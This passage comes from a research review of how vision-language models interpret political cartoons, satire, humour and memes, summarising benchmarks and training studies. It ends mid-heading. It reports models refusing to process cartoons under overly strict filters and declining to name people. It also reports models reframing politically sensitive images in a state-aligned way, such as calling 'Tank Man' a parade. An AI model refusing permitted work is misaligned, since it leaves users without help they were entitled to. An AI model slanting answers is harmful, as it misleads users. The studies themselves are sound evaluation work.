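Cartoons rarely state their date, so a model may also have to work out when one appeared. *MINED* includes questions that give the date indirectly, such as "when Jeff Bezos served as CEO of Amazon". Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on these but scored only 18.7%. In a cartoon, the clues are usually visual, such as who is in office, what phone somebody holds or the style of a uniform.

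*Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs can use such clues. It has three datasets:

- 887 photographs of Chinese artefacts, such as porcelain and coins, from five dynasties.
- 1,028 colour photographs from 1952 to 2025, showing sports, politics, disasters, electronics and other subjects. The researchers removed pictures with visible years, such as a "Beijing 2008" banner.
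- Descriptions of 400 news events from 1946 to 2025, which test whether models can match news to the right date and picture.

Zhou and colleagues tested six VLMs and found that the models often relied on colour, treating a greyscale picture as older regardless of what it showed. This shortcut could be a particular problem with cartoons, since artists still draw in black ink, although they didn't test any.

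Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to date some of the artefacts raised its accuracy on the others from 43.4% to 56.6%, where random guessing would get 20%. A few hundred examples can teach a model how porcelain changed over several centuries, but it cannot learn about an announcement made last week from older photographs, however many it is trained on.

### Topical jokes about events the models could know

Loakman and colleagues tested whether topical humour is hard for models even when the events happened well before their training cutoff. They compared 150 jokes of each of four types: puns on one word with two meanings, puns on two words that sound alike, Reddit jokes that need only common sense, and Reddit jokes about particular people or events. The Reddit jokes date from 2008 to 2019, and all eight models had training data extending to at least 2023. The jokes are text, so the models didn't have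 to recognise anyone in a picture.

One of the researchers scored all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Only GPT-4o produced a relatively high proportion of good explanations for the topical jokes.

In one joke, the detergent brand Tide can afford a Super Bowl advertisement thanks to its new teenage snack food market. The joke refers to the "Tide Pod Challenge" of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the larger Llama model all mentioned the challenge, but their smaller versions didn't. GPT-4o Mini used common sense to connect teenagers with detergent, but wrongly explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters, which presumably means more laundry.

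Loakman and colleagues conclude that topical jokes were the hardest type, but their regression suggests that they were only slightly harder than the other Reddit jokes. The regression estimates how joke type and model size affect the odds of a good explanation. The odds were 40% lower for ordinary Reddit jokes (e^−0.511 = 0.60) and 44% lower for topical ones (e^−0.574 = 0.56) than for puns on similar-sounding words. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from something both kinds of Reddit joke share, such as less predictable humour.

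Model size mattered much more. The odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times higher for the larger models (e^1.707), and the difference was most noticeable on topical jokes. Larger models can store more facts that are rare in their training data, so a small model may lack information about an event even if it happened years before the cutoff.

### Finding the real target of satirical news

A model can describe how a piece of satire works without knowing what it is about. Gupta, Liu and Joshi score these two abilities separately in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026). They collected 500 articles from the *Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satirical website, and 500 from its American counterpart, *The Onion*. Models could search the web first, then had to identify the *target* (the real event, person or phenomenon behind each article)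 and explain the satire.

The researchers compared a plain prompt with a structured one that told the model to treat the narrator as unreliable, then to explain the gap between what the narrator says and what the author means. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for the Australian articles:

| | Target: plain | Target: structured | Explanation: plain | Explanation: structured |
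|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.76 | 1.97 | 2.75 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 3.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 1.97 | 2.83 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.08 | 4.14 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.48 | 4.54 | 4.98 | 5.00 |

The structured prompt raised the four small models' explanation scores by an average of 0.56 points but their target scores by only 0.14. Instructions on how to analyse satire evidently do little to help a model identify the event behind it. The small models often repeated an article's invented characters and events as if they were real.

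The two GPT-5.6 models did far better, although Gupta and colleagues tested them on only 100 articles. The models mostly answered without searching, so their training data probably covered many of the targets already. Like the others, they scored lower on the target than on the explanation.

The explanation scores are less trustworthy. The judge had no verified account of the real events, so it could give a high score to a plausible explanation that was wrong. Three people who scored 50 of Llama's answers agreed well about the target (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the explanation (0.36). The judge also scored the targets lower than they did, with an average of 1.98 compared with their 2.70.

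With the plain prompt, the small models' target scores were 0.01 to 0.33 points lower for the Australian articles than for the American ones. The models may have learned less about Australian politics, but the articles came from only one publication per country, so the difference could also come from writing style or choice of topics.

The numbers don't apply to cartoons. A model would probably find the same target harder to identify in an unlabelled drawing, which may provide only a face, than in an article that spells out names and events. Many of the articles are also about general habits rather than news. One, for example, is about a woman who stops scrolling on her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year.

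The distinction between target and explanation does apply here. A model might say that the railway cartoon criticises a powerful official for harming someone in the name of helping them. This describes the satire quite well but would also fit hundreds of other cartoons. A judge that didn't know about the railways might still give it a high score.

### Models that decline to name people

A model may also interpret a cartoon correctly but withhold or change part of its interpretation in the answer. Some developers train their models not to identify real people from their faces. Without the name, such a model's explanation of a political cartoon can look the same as one from a model that didn't recognise anyone.

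Some of the results from LiveVQA fit this pattern. The table shows how often models correctly identified different things in news images:

| | People | Places | Organisations | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 46.4% | 23.2% | 35.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 6.3% | 38.8% | 50.7% | 15.2% |
| o3, built-in image search | 4.5% | 47.5% | 57.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1, image and text search | 35.8% | 42.9% | 55.9% | 33.1% |

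GPT-4.1 did better than Gemini on everything except people. It seems unlikely that the model had learned so much about places and organisations but so little about faces. OpenAI's o3 named even fewer people despite having image search. GPT-4.1 named many more when a separate search tool supplied web pages, perhaps because it was willing to repeat a name it had read.

This is indirect evidence, because Fu and colleagues don't say how many of the failures on people were refusals. Overall, GPT-4.1 did not attempt 52.4% of the questions, compared with 58.4% for Gemini. Separate counts of refusals and wrong names for each type of question would show whether GPT-4.1 declined to name people or failed to recognise them.

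Filters can also block a whole picture. The Debrief's *Visual Reasoning* describes a study in which Qwen models frequently refused to process cartoons because of overly strict content restrictions, so they missed many questions about them. Scores lowered by refusals don't show how well the models would have understood the cartoons.

### Models that reframe political images

A *reframed* answer is harder to detect than a refusal, because the model appears to answer the question. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, audited nine open-weight VLMs, seven from China and two from elsewhere. The main set has 200 images on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. One is "Tank Man", the 1989 photograph of a man standing in front of a column of tanks in Beijing. A model that calls it "a military parade"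 has given an answer but left out the protest.

The researchers recorded refusals separately from *state-aligned framing*, which they define as an answer that advances the government's official account. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, labeled 10.9% of 21,708 answers as state-aligned and 4.1% as refusals. The true rate of state-aligned framing is probably higher, because the judge missed more than half of the state-aligned answers that three people identified in a sample. Most of the answers it flagged in that sample were state-aligned.

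Framing was more common with Chinese prompts than with English ones for every model, and nearly three times as common overall (16.0% versus 5.9%). Models from China had a higher rate (12.9%) than the others (4.0%), though the size of this difference depended heavily on the judge.

Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became less common and framing much more common:

| | Refused | State-aligned framing |
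|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A benchmark that counted only refusals would make the models appear to have become more open. Framing may have risen partly because the newer models' answers were about four times as long, which gave them more opportunities to include a slanted statement.

Models usually have to recognise an image before they reframe it. Yang and colleagues reduced 14 well-known images to silhouettes. The models still gave state-aligned answers about a silhouette of a 1989 hunger strike in 9 of 54 trials, but gave none about silhouettes of a cat, a child and a formal portrait. They seem to have responded to what they recognised rather than to dark shapes in general.

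The researchers also compared pictures of 52 subjects with questions that named the same subjects in text. Framing rose from 9.8% with the picture to 36.5% with the name, and refusals rose from 1.4% to 25.0%. Models may have failed to recognise many of the pictures. But the tasks also differed, since models had to describe the image in one and introduce the subject in the other, which leaves much more room for political claims.

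The audit doesn't prove that a model knew the facts it left out. The same model answered differently about the same image in Chinese and English, which suggests that it may have known them. However, it may also have learned different accounts of the event from Chinese and English texts, and may be repeating the one it associates with the language of the question. Asking for the missing fact directly, in both languages and without the picture, would help distinguish these cases. If the model gives the fact in English, it has learned it, and more training data about the event may not change its Chinese answers.

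## Putting the facts together: evidence on inference

Researchers have studied inference mostly with captioned cartoons and two-panel comics. Many of these can be understood with only everyday knowledge, so a model's wrong answer is better evidence of weak inference than it would be with political satire.

### Noticing and resolving an incongruity

Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, list three families of theories about humour. Jokes may express hostility or superiority, release people from a constraint, or set up and resolve an *incongruity*, something that clashes with what people expect. The third theory suits cartoons well and divides the inference into three steps. The viewer notices the incongruity, searches for a background fact that makes sense of it, and chooses between rival readings.

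The *New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption every week and invites readers to write one. One by Drew Dernavich shows enormous mugs, and its winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?" A viewer might notice two odd things, the size of the mugs and the request for a cow. One chain of facts explains both: people put milk in coffee, someone at the table usually passes it, milk comes from cows, and mugs this big would need a whole cow's worth.

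The request in the caption could also be literal, since some households own a milk jug shaped like a cow, or the speaker might want beef. Either would explain the word "cow" but not the size of the mugs, so the earlier interpretation is better.

Another reader submitted "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous" for the same cartoon. To understand this caption, a viewer has to recall that coffee keeps people awake but doesn't need to think about milk. The picture therefore doesn't determine which fact about coffee matters. A viewer needs some idea of how the joke might work before choosing a fact, so the choice is part of the inference.

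Zhang and Niu (2025), in *Let Androids Dream*, express this with a formula, in which the context is whatever background knowledge the viewer brings:

P(meaning | image) = sum over all contexts of P(meaning | image, context) × P(context | image)

Suppose a model explains the cow joke 90% of the time when it retrieves the fact that people put milk in coffee, and never when it doesn't. If it retrieves that fact only 30% of the time, it will succeed 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). Adding the fact to the prompt would raise its success rate to 90%, even though the fact was already stored in the model. Methods that improve inference without supplying facts are therefore especially informative.

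### Drawings and descriptions of them

Hessel and colleagues turned 14 years of the *New Yorker* contest into a benchmark with 704 cartoons and three tasks:

- *Matching.* The model picks the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five options. The other four were finalists in other weeks' contests.
- *Ranking.* The model sees two captions for the same cartoon and picks the one that people rated more highly.
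- *Explanation.* The model explains why a caption is funny.

Some models received the drawing, and others received a description. These are some of the results from 2023, with ranking scores based on readers' votes:

| | Matching | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| T5-11B, caption only | 19.4% | 59.4% |
| CLIP, drawing | 62.3% | 57.0% |
| T5-11B, description by an image model | 51.8% | 60.3% |
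| T5-11B, description by people | 70.8% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4, description by people | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| People, drawing | 94.0% | 83.7% |

The two rows for T5-11B with descriptions are a fairer test of how much seeing matters than the difference between CLIP and GPT-4, because they use the same language model. T5-11B did 19 points better at matching when people wrote the descriptions. The difference between CLIP and GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of seeing, since GPT-4 is also a far more capable model.

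As in YesBut V2, however, the human descriptions helped with inference as well as perception. The annotators also explained what was unusual about each cartoon, which completes the first step of the inference, and linked to relevant Wikipedia articles.

Even with all this help, GPT-4 made mistakes. Judges preferred a human explanation to GPT-4's in 67.7% of comparisons. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 identified the hole as the modern architecture. It evidently drew on the fact that people complain about modern buildings, but applied it to the wrong object.

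The ranking task is much weaker evidence about inference. T5-11B could partly predict which captions readers would like without any information about the cartoon, scoring 59.4%. For captions that the magazine's editors had chosen, it scored 64.5%, almost the same as people who saw the drawings (64.6%).

The human score for matching may be unusually high, since it came from two of the researchers and someone familiar with the project. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 people without special expertise, who scored only 53.0%. A professional with long experience of the contest scored 100%. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.3% from the drawings, so a model from 2025 could match captions better than many people. It also beat DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.0% from human descriptions, so having to read the drawing was evidently not a decisive handicap for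 o3.

### Does skill at mathematics help with jokes?

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumorBench, which tests whether models can explain cartoon jokes without seeing the images. Models receive the caption and a written description of the cartoon, and explain the joke in under 200 words. For each of about 300 cartoons, experts listed one to three points that an explanation has to mention, 499 in all.

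In one cartoon, a politician in a forest gives a speech to a deer, a snake and other animals. The caption reads, "As a weasel, I need your vote." An explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels as an insult, and that the word here also means the animal.

o3 covered 87.5% of the required points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 covered about 80%. The true figures are probably a little lower, because the LLM judge was somewhat lenient. In a sample that people had also marked, it accepted 14.8% of the answers that people had rejected, and rejected 6.5% of those they had accepted.

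Models that did well on science and abstract puzzles also tended to do well on HumorBench. The correlation was 0.74 with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.94 with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. But the published significance levels imply that the first figure comes from only nine models and the second from only six. Larger and newer models tend to do better at everything, including remembering facts, so the correlations don't show that reasoning skill causes better understanding of jokes.

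The training comparisons are stronger evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error on science and mathematics problems, starting from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. It did much better than V3 on HumorBench and almost as well as DeepSeek-R1, whose training also included other kinds of text. On the 100 points that models most often missed, R1-Zero and R1 both scored 51.2% and V3 about 40%. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which Microsoft trained on mathematics and code, also beat its base model. Mathematics problems teach a model little commonsense or cultural knowledge, so the improvement probably comes from better use of facts the models already had.

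Part of the improvement may be an artefact of the scoring. R1-Zero and Phi-4 included their reasoning in their answers, and Narad and colleagues kept up to the last 1,000 tokens of each answer, several times the 200-word limit. The judge had instructions not to penalise extra detail. A long answer that considers several readings has more chances to mention the right point, even if the model settles on a different one. This objection applies less to R1, which scored 79.8% on the whole benchmark compared with 72.2% for V3, but R1's broader training might have added some useful knowledge. A cleaner test would mark only the final explanation, at the same length for every model.

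### The jokes that models missed

Cultural references made up 17.7% of the 100 points that models found hardest, compared with 19.0% of all the points. If missing cultural knowledge were the main problem, their share should have been higher among the hardest points. Wordplay was also slightly less common among the hardest points (19.0%, compared with 24.4% overall). o3 sorted the points into these categories, so some labels may be wrong.

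Several of the hardest jokes depend on simple facts. In one, a woman sits in bed beside a large snow globe containing a snowman and says, "I think the Manhattan skyline is getting suspicious." Only 17% of models explained that she is cheating on another snow globe, which contains the Manhattan skyline. The models surely had information about snow globes and affairs. The difficulty is inferring that the skyline must also be a snow globe and that it is her partner.

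Other low scores are less convincing. One cartoon shows a man sitting contentedly on a giant egg while a woman says, "I don't know how to tell him it's not his." Only 27% of models stated that the egg can't be his because humans don't lay eggs. Some of the others may have left this out because it is too obvious to mention.

Cultural knowledge does matter in some cases. In another cartoon, a giant face peers over a building. It resembles a man on a rooftop, and a woman asks the man how much he spent at Macy's. The face belongs to a balloon in the department store's Thanksgiving parade, which 40% of models recognized. A model must have learned about the parade to work this out, but even then it may connect Macy's only with shopping.

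Vural and colleagues give a similar example. A model they trained on cartoons identified wordplay on "plane" but missed that the cartoon was about Superman. After more training, its explanation mentioned the popular-culture connection, but it cited as evidence a flying pose that wasn't in the cartoon and still didn't explain the catchphrase behind the joke.

### Training on cartoons

Vural and colleagues tried to teach models the whole process of resolving an incongruity. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM, in three stages:

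1. *Reading.* The model reads discussions by caption writers, editors' analyses and guides to writing captions, along with some general text.
2. *Worked examples.* It learns from step-by-step solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote from human descriptions of the cartoons. The solutions describe the scene, say what is odd about it and test each caption.
3. *Rewards.* The model solves problems by itself and receives a reward for choosing the right caption and using the right format. When it is right, it can earn more for reasoning that mentions important visual details and follows the style of caption writers.

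In one worked example, a giant amoeba sits in an airline seat beside an annoyed man. The solution rejects a caption about a medical bill because nothing in the scene relates to medicine. It chooses "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats", which applies a rule for large human passengers to a creature that is normally microscopic.

The training raised the matching scores of all three models. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 42.7% to 59.7%, and the largest, with 72 billion, improved from 56.0% to 69.3%. Asking the smallest model to reason step by step, without the training, raised its score only to 46.3%.

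The first stage teaches facts about cartoons and culture, so some of the improvement could come from new knowledge. Vural and colleagues trained the smallest model with different combinations of the stages, which gives a way to check:

| Training of the 7B model | Matching | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| Reading | 41.0% | 51.7% |
| Worked examples | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| Rewards | 56.7% | 59.0% |
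| Reading and rewards | 46.0% | 52.0% |
| Worked examples and rewards | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| All three | 59.7% | 64.4% |

Reading alone made the model slightly worse. Adding it to the other two stages contributed only 2.3 of the 17 points gained in matching, so new knowledge from the reading explains little of that improvement. It may explain more of the improvement in ranking, where reading added 6.2 of the 9.4 points. This makes sense because ranking depends on which captions people like, a subject that guides to caption writing discuss.

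In matching, rewards alone provided 14 of the 17 points gained. Vural and colleagues describe the worked examples as the main source of improvement, but the table doesn't support this for matching. The special rewards for visual detail and style didn't help with matching. After the first two stages, the model scored 60.7% with rewards only for correct answers and format, slightly more than with the full set. The model may have learned to notice incongruities, but it may also have become better at comparing five options or at reading drawings.

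The trained model also improved on Hu and colleagues' YesBut comics, which it had not trained on. Its score for choosing a comic's message rose from 43.2% to 74.9%. This suggests a general skill, though the first score is suspiciously low, since the older LLaVA-1.6-13B had scored 69.2% in the comics' original test. The untrained model may have struggled with the question format, which practice at multiple-choice questions would have fixed.

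### Learning from true-or-false statements

In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang and colleagues trained models using only reinforcement learning, with pictures from II-Bench. GPT-4.1 wrote about ten true-or-false statements for each picture, some about visible details and some about the implied meaning. The model describes the picture, analyses what it implies, then judges whether the statements are true. Zhang and colleagues trained their main models on only 984 statements about 100 pictures.

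They then tested the models on pictures with six-option questions about the implied meaning, and with open questions that GPT-4o marked from 1 to 5:

| | Multiple choice: before | Multiple choice: after | Open question: before | Open question: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48% | 64% | 2.44 | 3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46% | 74% | 2.34 | 3.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 62% | 78% | 3.08 | 3.94 |

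Zhang and colleagues argue that the models already had "latent knowledge" and that the rewards taught them to use it. The small amount of training supports this, because a hundred pictures can't teach a model many of the symbols and conventions found in other pictures.

The models may have seen some of the test pictures during training. Zhang and Niu's paper shows that the 50 pictures in the multiple-choice test also come from II-Bench. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the training pictures out of the true-or-false test, but don't say whether they did so for the multiple-choice test. If the training pictures and the 50 test pictures were both random samples of II-Bench's 1,222 pictures, about four of the 50 would have been in the training set, too few to explain the 7B model's 14 extra correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model on almost all of the pictures, its multiple-choice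 score stayed at 74%, so familiarity with the pictures probably matters little.

The models may simply have become better at answering questions. This is harder to rule out, and some of their results on other benchmarks suggest it. The 32B model improved from 33.6% to 49.8% on MMMU, the test of college-level knowledge. But before training it had scored lower than the 3B model (42.3%), which suggests that something other than knowledge or inference was holding it back. On VisualPuzzles, which requires little knowledge, the three models improved by only 2.2 to 2.8 points. Training another copy on true-or-false statements about ordinary photographs would show how much of the improvement came from learning about implied meanings.

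Zhang and colleagues also trained the 7B model to imitate 984 solutions written by Claude. Its multiple-choice score fell from 46% to 28%, while its score on open questions rose from 2.34 to 3.34. The researchers explain that the model learned to write long answers mixing several, sometimes contradictory, interpretations, which the LLM judge wrongly scored as deep. A model can imitate the style of an interpretation without getting better at choosing the right one.

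The MetaphorStar models no longer lead on this test. Zhang and Niu report 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without search, ten points more than the best MetaphorStar model.

### Changing how a model works through a picture

Researchers can also try to improve inference without changing the model at all.

In *CARGO-T*, Nandy, Seetharaman and colleagues (2026) ask a model to write a graph of causes and effects as a short piece of code before it explains a picture. For a comic about high heels, the graph might link the wish to look fashionable to the heels, and the heels to sore feet, which makes the contradiction explicit.

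They tested this on the YesBut comics that Nandy had helped to collect earlier. The scores below measure how closely a model's explanation resembles one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Plain question | Chain-of-thought | Best other method | Cause-and-effect graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.348 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.337 | 0.304 | 0.337 | 0.363 |
| GPT-4o | 0.357 | 0.334 | 0.366 | 0.373 |

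The graph did best each time, but the differences are small and may not reflect better understanding. The scores combine three measures of similarity in wording and meaning, so a model could score higher by writing answers close to the reference in length and style. In a more direct test, GPT-4 judged that the right explanation followed from MiniCPM's reasoning for 45.1% of the graphs and 40.8% of the ordinary chains of thought.

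The graph also raised GPT-4o's accuracy at detecting satire from 42.6% to 43.2%, but calling every image satirical would do about as well.

*SatireDecoder* gives the model more help. One tool lists the objects in each half of a comic, a second describes each half, and the language model Qwen2 compares the two. The VLM receives all this and then lists the objects itself, describes the scene and explains the satire. It repeats the process with different amounts of randomness, and the researchers keep the attempt whose objects and description agree best with the tools. For objects, they measure agreement like this:

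agreement = objects on both lists ÷ objects on either list

If the model lists a shoe, a foot and a plaster, and the tool lists a shoe, a foot and a floor, the agreement is 2/4, or 0.5.

Three people judged the explanations of 100 comics. The table shows how often they considered the interpretation correct:

| | Model alone | With the tools | With the tools and the agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|
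| LLaVA-7B | 25.7% | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.0% | 34.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.3% | 65.7% | 71.3% |

The method achieves these large gains without searching for facts, but much of the improvement probably came from identifying what was in the images more accurately. The agreement check compares only objects and descriptions, not interpretations, yet it provided more than half of the gain for all three models. It also reduced LLaVA's share of hallucinated objects from 55.4% to 36.5%. Removing Qwen2's comparison of the two halves, the part of the method closest to noticing an incongruity, lowered LLaVA's score by 8.3 points. Removing the object list or the descriptions lowered it more, by 12.0 and 14.7 points respectively. Qwen2 may also have contributed some knowledge that LLaVA lacked.

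The newest of the three VLMs gained least, so the method might do little for current models, which make fewer such errors.

Zhang and Niu found a similar pattern with a method that can run with or without search. The model first describes the picture and extracts seven keywords about its mood, subject and rhetorical devices, then reasons from these. Chain-of-thought alone helped little. Adding the structured description produced most of the method's gain on three of the four measures, without any search. A description that draws attention to mood and rhetoric may help a model both perceive the picture and recall the right facts.

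### When longer reasoning harms seeing

More reasoning gives a model more chances to find a relevant fact and reject a poor interpretation, but it can also make the model worse at perceiving the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three reasoning VLMs at different points and made them answer immediately. On four benchmarks of mathematics, logic and general vision, accuracy first rose with more reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On the two benchmarks that depended most on vision, it fell by more than 2 points from its peak.

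They also had GPT-5 sort the mistakes that one of the models, Vision-R1, made after reasoning in full:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misread or invented something in the picture | 55.2% |
| Faulty logic | 33.1% |
| Missing or wrong knowledge | 11.7% |

In many of the cases where the model misread the picture, it would have answered correctly if it had stopped earlier. Tian and colleagues put the figure at 32.35% but also describe it as a majority of these errors. Both are true if 32.35% is a share of all errors, since misread pictures account for 55.23% of all errors and 32.35/55.23 is 59%. The figure is probably too high, because they counted an error as avoidable if the model was right at any of several stopping points, and some of those answers would have been lucky guesses.

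The likely cause is that a model's own text draws its attention away from the image. As Vision-R1's reasoning grew longer, the share of its attention on the image fell almost to zero. Showing the image again at intervals raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. Tian and colleagues also trained a model with extra rewards for correctly judging simple statements about the image during its reasoning. The model beat the best earlier model of its size by 2.0 points on mathematical benchmarks and 3.2 points on general ones.

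None of these tests used satire, but the same thing could happen with a cartoon. A model might correctly notice that a patient's leg is healthy, then write several paragraphs about surgery and end up explaining the cartoon as if the leg were diseased.

Longer reasoning can also hurt when a model has no image to forget. In Narad and colleagues' tests on HumorBench, where models work from text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.4% without extended reasoning and 83.6% with a budget of 1,024 tokens, but did worse with larger budgets. The o-series models and Qwen Plus generally improved when allowed to reason more. A larger budget doesn't always lead to much longer reasoning, since Qwen Plus rarely used more than 400 tokens even when allowed 2,000. Narad and colleagues don't explain Claude's decline, but it may have found the right interpretation early and then replaced it with a more elaborate one.

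## What changes when the missing knowledge is supplied

Researchers can test how much missing facts matter by adding correct background notes to the prompt. They can also use *retrieval*, in which a system searches an outside source and passes the results to the model before it answers. Retrieval is closer to how people use these models, but its success also depends on whether the search finds the right facts.

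### Background notes for South Asian memes

Dipto and colleagues collected 1,000 South Asian memes for MemeCULT-1K, about a third each in Bengali, English and Hindi. Annotators wrote three explanations of each meme and a short note on its cultural background. Thirteen VLMs explained each meme in one sentence, once from the image alone and once from the image and the note.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged nine of the models on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

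| | Meme only | Meme and note | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.78 | 3.60 | 0.82 |
| Bengali | 2.14 | 3.28 | 1.14 |
| Hindi | 2.78 | 3.41 | 0.63 |

All nine models improved in every language, and three people who rated a sample of the answers found the same.

The notes halved the gap between Bengali and English, from 0.64 to 0.32 points. The researchers labeled only 31% of the Bengali memes as requiring cultural knowledge, compared with 41% of the English ones, so weaker knowledge of Bengali culture doesn't explain the gap well. In 72% of the Bengali memes, the main difficulty was understanding an everyday situation. The published example notes are in English, so they may have helped simply by explaining the memes to models that had trouble reading Bengali.

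Dipto and colleagues also measured how closely each answer resembled the human explanations in meaning, but this measure seems to reward copying. With the notes, the small InternVL3.5-2B scored 66.1 out of 100 on the English memes, well above Gemini 2.5 Flash (58.2), but human raters gave InternVL 3.23 out of 5 and Gemini 4.10. InternVL may have repeated much of the note, whose wording often resembles the explanations.

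### Notes that give away the joke

Some of the notes almost explain the meme's point. For example, one meme is about two cricketers, Mushfiqur Rahim and Nurul Hasan Shohan, who both break the stumps before catching the ball. Its note includes the fact that they make similar mistakes, which is most of the joke.

Another meme shows an inner sleeve riding up to the elbow as someone puts on a second long-sleeved top in cold weather. A model given only the image wrote about sweat stains, but with the note it gave almost the same explanation as the annotators. The joke isn't specific to South Asia, so the note must have helped with something other than cultural knowledge. The notes on social knowledge in YesBut V2 had the same weakness.

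Background can supply facts and still leave the inference to the model. *SEAF* (2026), a method for detecting sarcasm, has a model write the background under a prompt that allows facts about the people and things in a post but forbids judgments about sarcasm or the author's intention. One post invents a pardon for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. to mock the denial that nepotism played a part in Joe Biden's pardon of his son. The background covers Biden's pardon in December 2024 and an incident involving Kennedy and a bear in Central Park, which became public in August 2024, but a reader still has to work out what the invented pardon is mocking.

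### What the notes did not fix

Dipto and colleagues also had two annotators sort the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 12B by main cause, and checked which errors disappeared when the models received the notes. The table shows the results averaged over the three languages. It omits errors that contradicted the picture, which made up less than 2% of each model's errors.

| Cause of error | Gemini: share of errors | Gemini: fixed by the note | Gemma: share of errors | Gemma: fixed by the note |
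|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the wrong person or reference | 35% | 27% | 9% | 19% |
| Lacked cultural background | 20% | 24% | 49% | 18% |
| Misread the language | 16% | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Explained only part of the joke | 12% | 42% | 3% | 30% |
| Took the meme literally | 9% | 26% | 19% | 23% |
| Invented something | 7% | 26% | 5% | 29% |
| All errors | | 27% | | 19% |

Most errors remained after the model was given the notes, even errors that the annotators had attributed to missing cultural background. The notes are only two or three sentences long, so some probably lacked the crucial fact. The annotators recorded only the most obvious problem with each answer, so some answers may have had others. The model may also have had the right fact in some cases but failed to connect it to the picture. The judge's scores could still rise, because a note can improve an explanation without making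 it correct.

Language errors were among the hardest to fix. They included mistaking Bengali in Roman letters for English and missing a Hindi pun that depends on switching between two scripts. A note about cultural background doesn't help much if the model can't work out what the words sound like.

The benefit also varied by language. For Gemini, the notes fixed 44% of the errors on Bengali memes but only 22% of those on English memes and 17% of those on Hindi memes. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 100 errors, so the percentages for individual causes within a language are very rough.

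### Defining internet slang

The experiment in *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is less likely to give away the answer. Its dataset, CHIME, contains 1,458 phrases that became memes on the Chinese internet, such as "treetree", which means crunchy and comes from a food streamer's pronunciation of the Chinese word. CHIME has no images, so the results don't measure how well models recognise what a picture shows.

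The model chooses which of five phrases fills the blank in a sentence. In one condition, Xie and colleagues also gave it the meanings of all five phrases, but it still had to decide which meaning suited the sentence.

| | Phrases only | With definitions | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.9% | 89.7% | 46% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 76.4% | 88.7% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 89.6% | 61% |
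| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.8% | 88.1% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.0% | 88.1% | 62% |
| GLM-4-9B | 52.6% | 69.2% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6% | 78.6% | 56% |

GPT-4o scored 7.5 points below DeepSeek-V3 without the definitions and level with it when given them, which is good evidence that the two models differed mainly in how many of the phrases they knew. With definitions, the five strongest models scored about as well as people did without them (88.6% on a sample of the questions).

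The smaller models had problems besides missing knowledge. GLM-4-9B still got 31% of the questions wrong when given every definition. Some of the larger models' remaining errors may come from ambiguous questions. The wrong options were the phrases most similar to the right one, so more than one option may fit. Even the best of three people got 9% wrong.

Choosing a phrase for a sentence takes far less inference than explaining a picture. CHIME therefore shows that models can use a definition when the task makes its relevance obvious, but not that they could pick out the relevant fact about Zhuge Liang from dozens of stories.

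### How KAR looks things up

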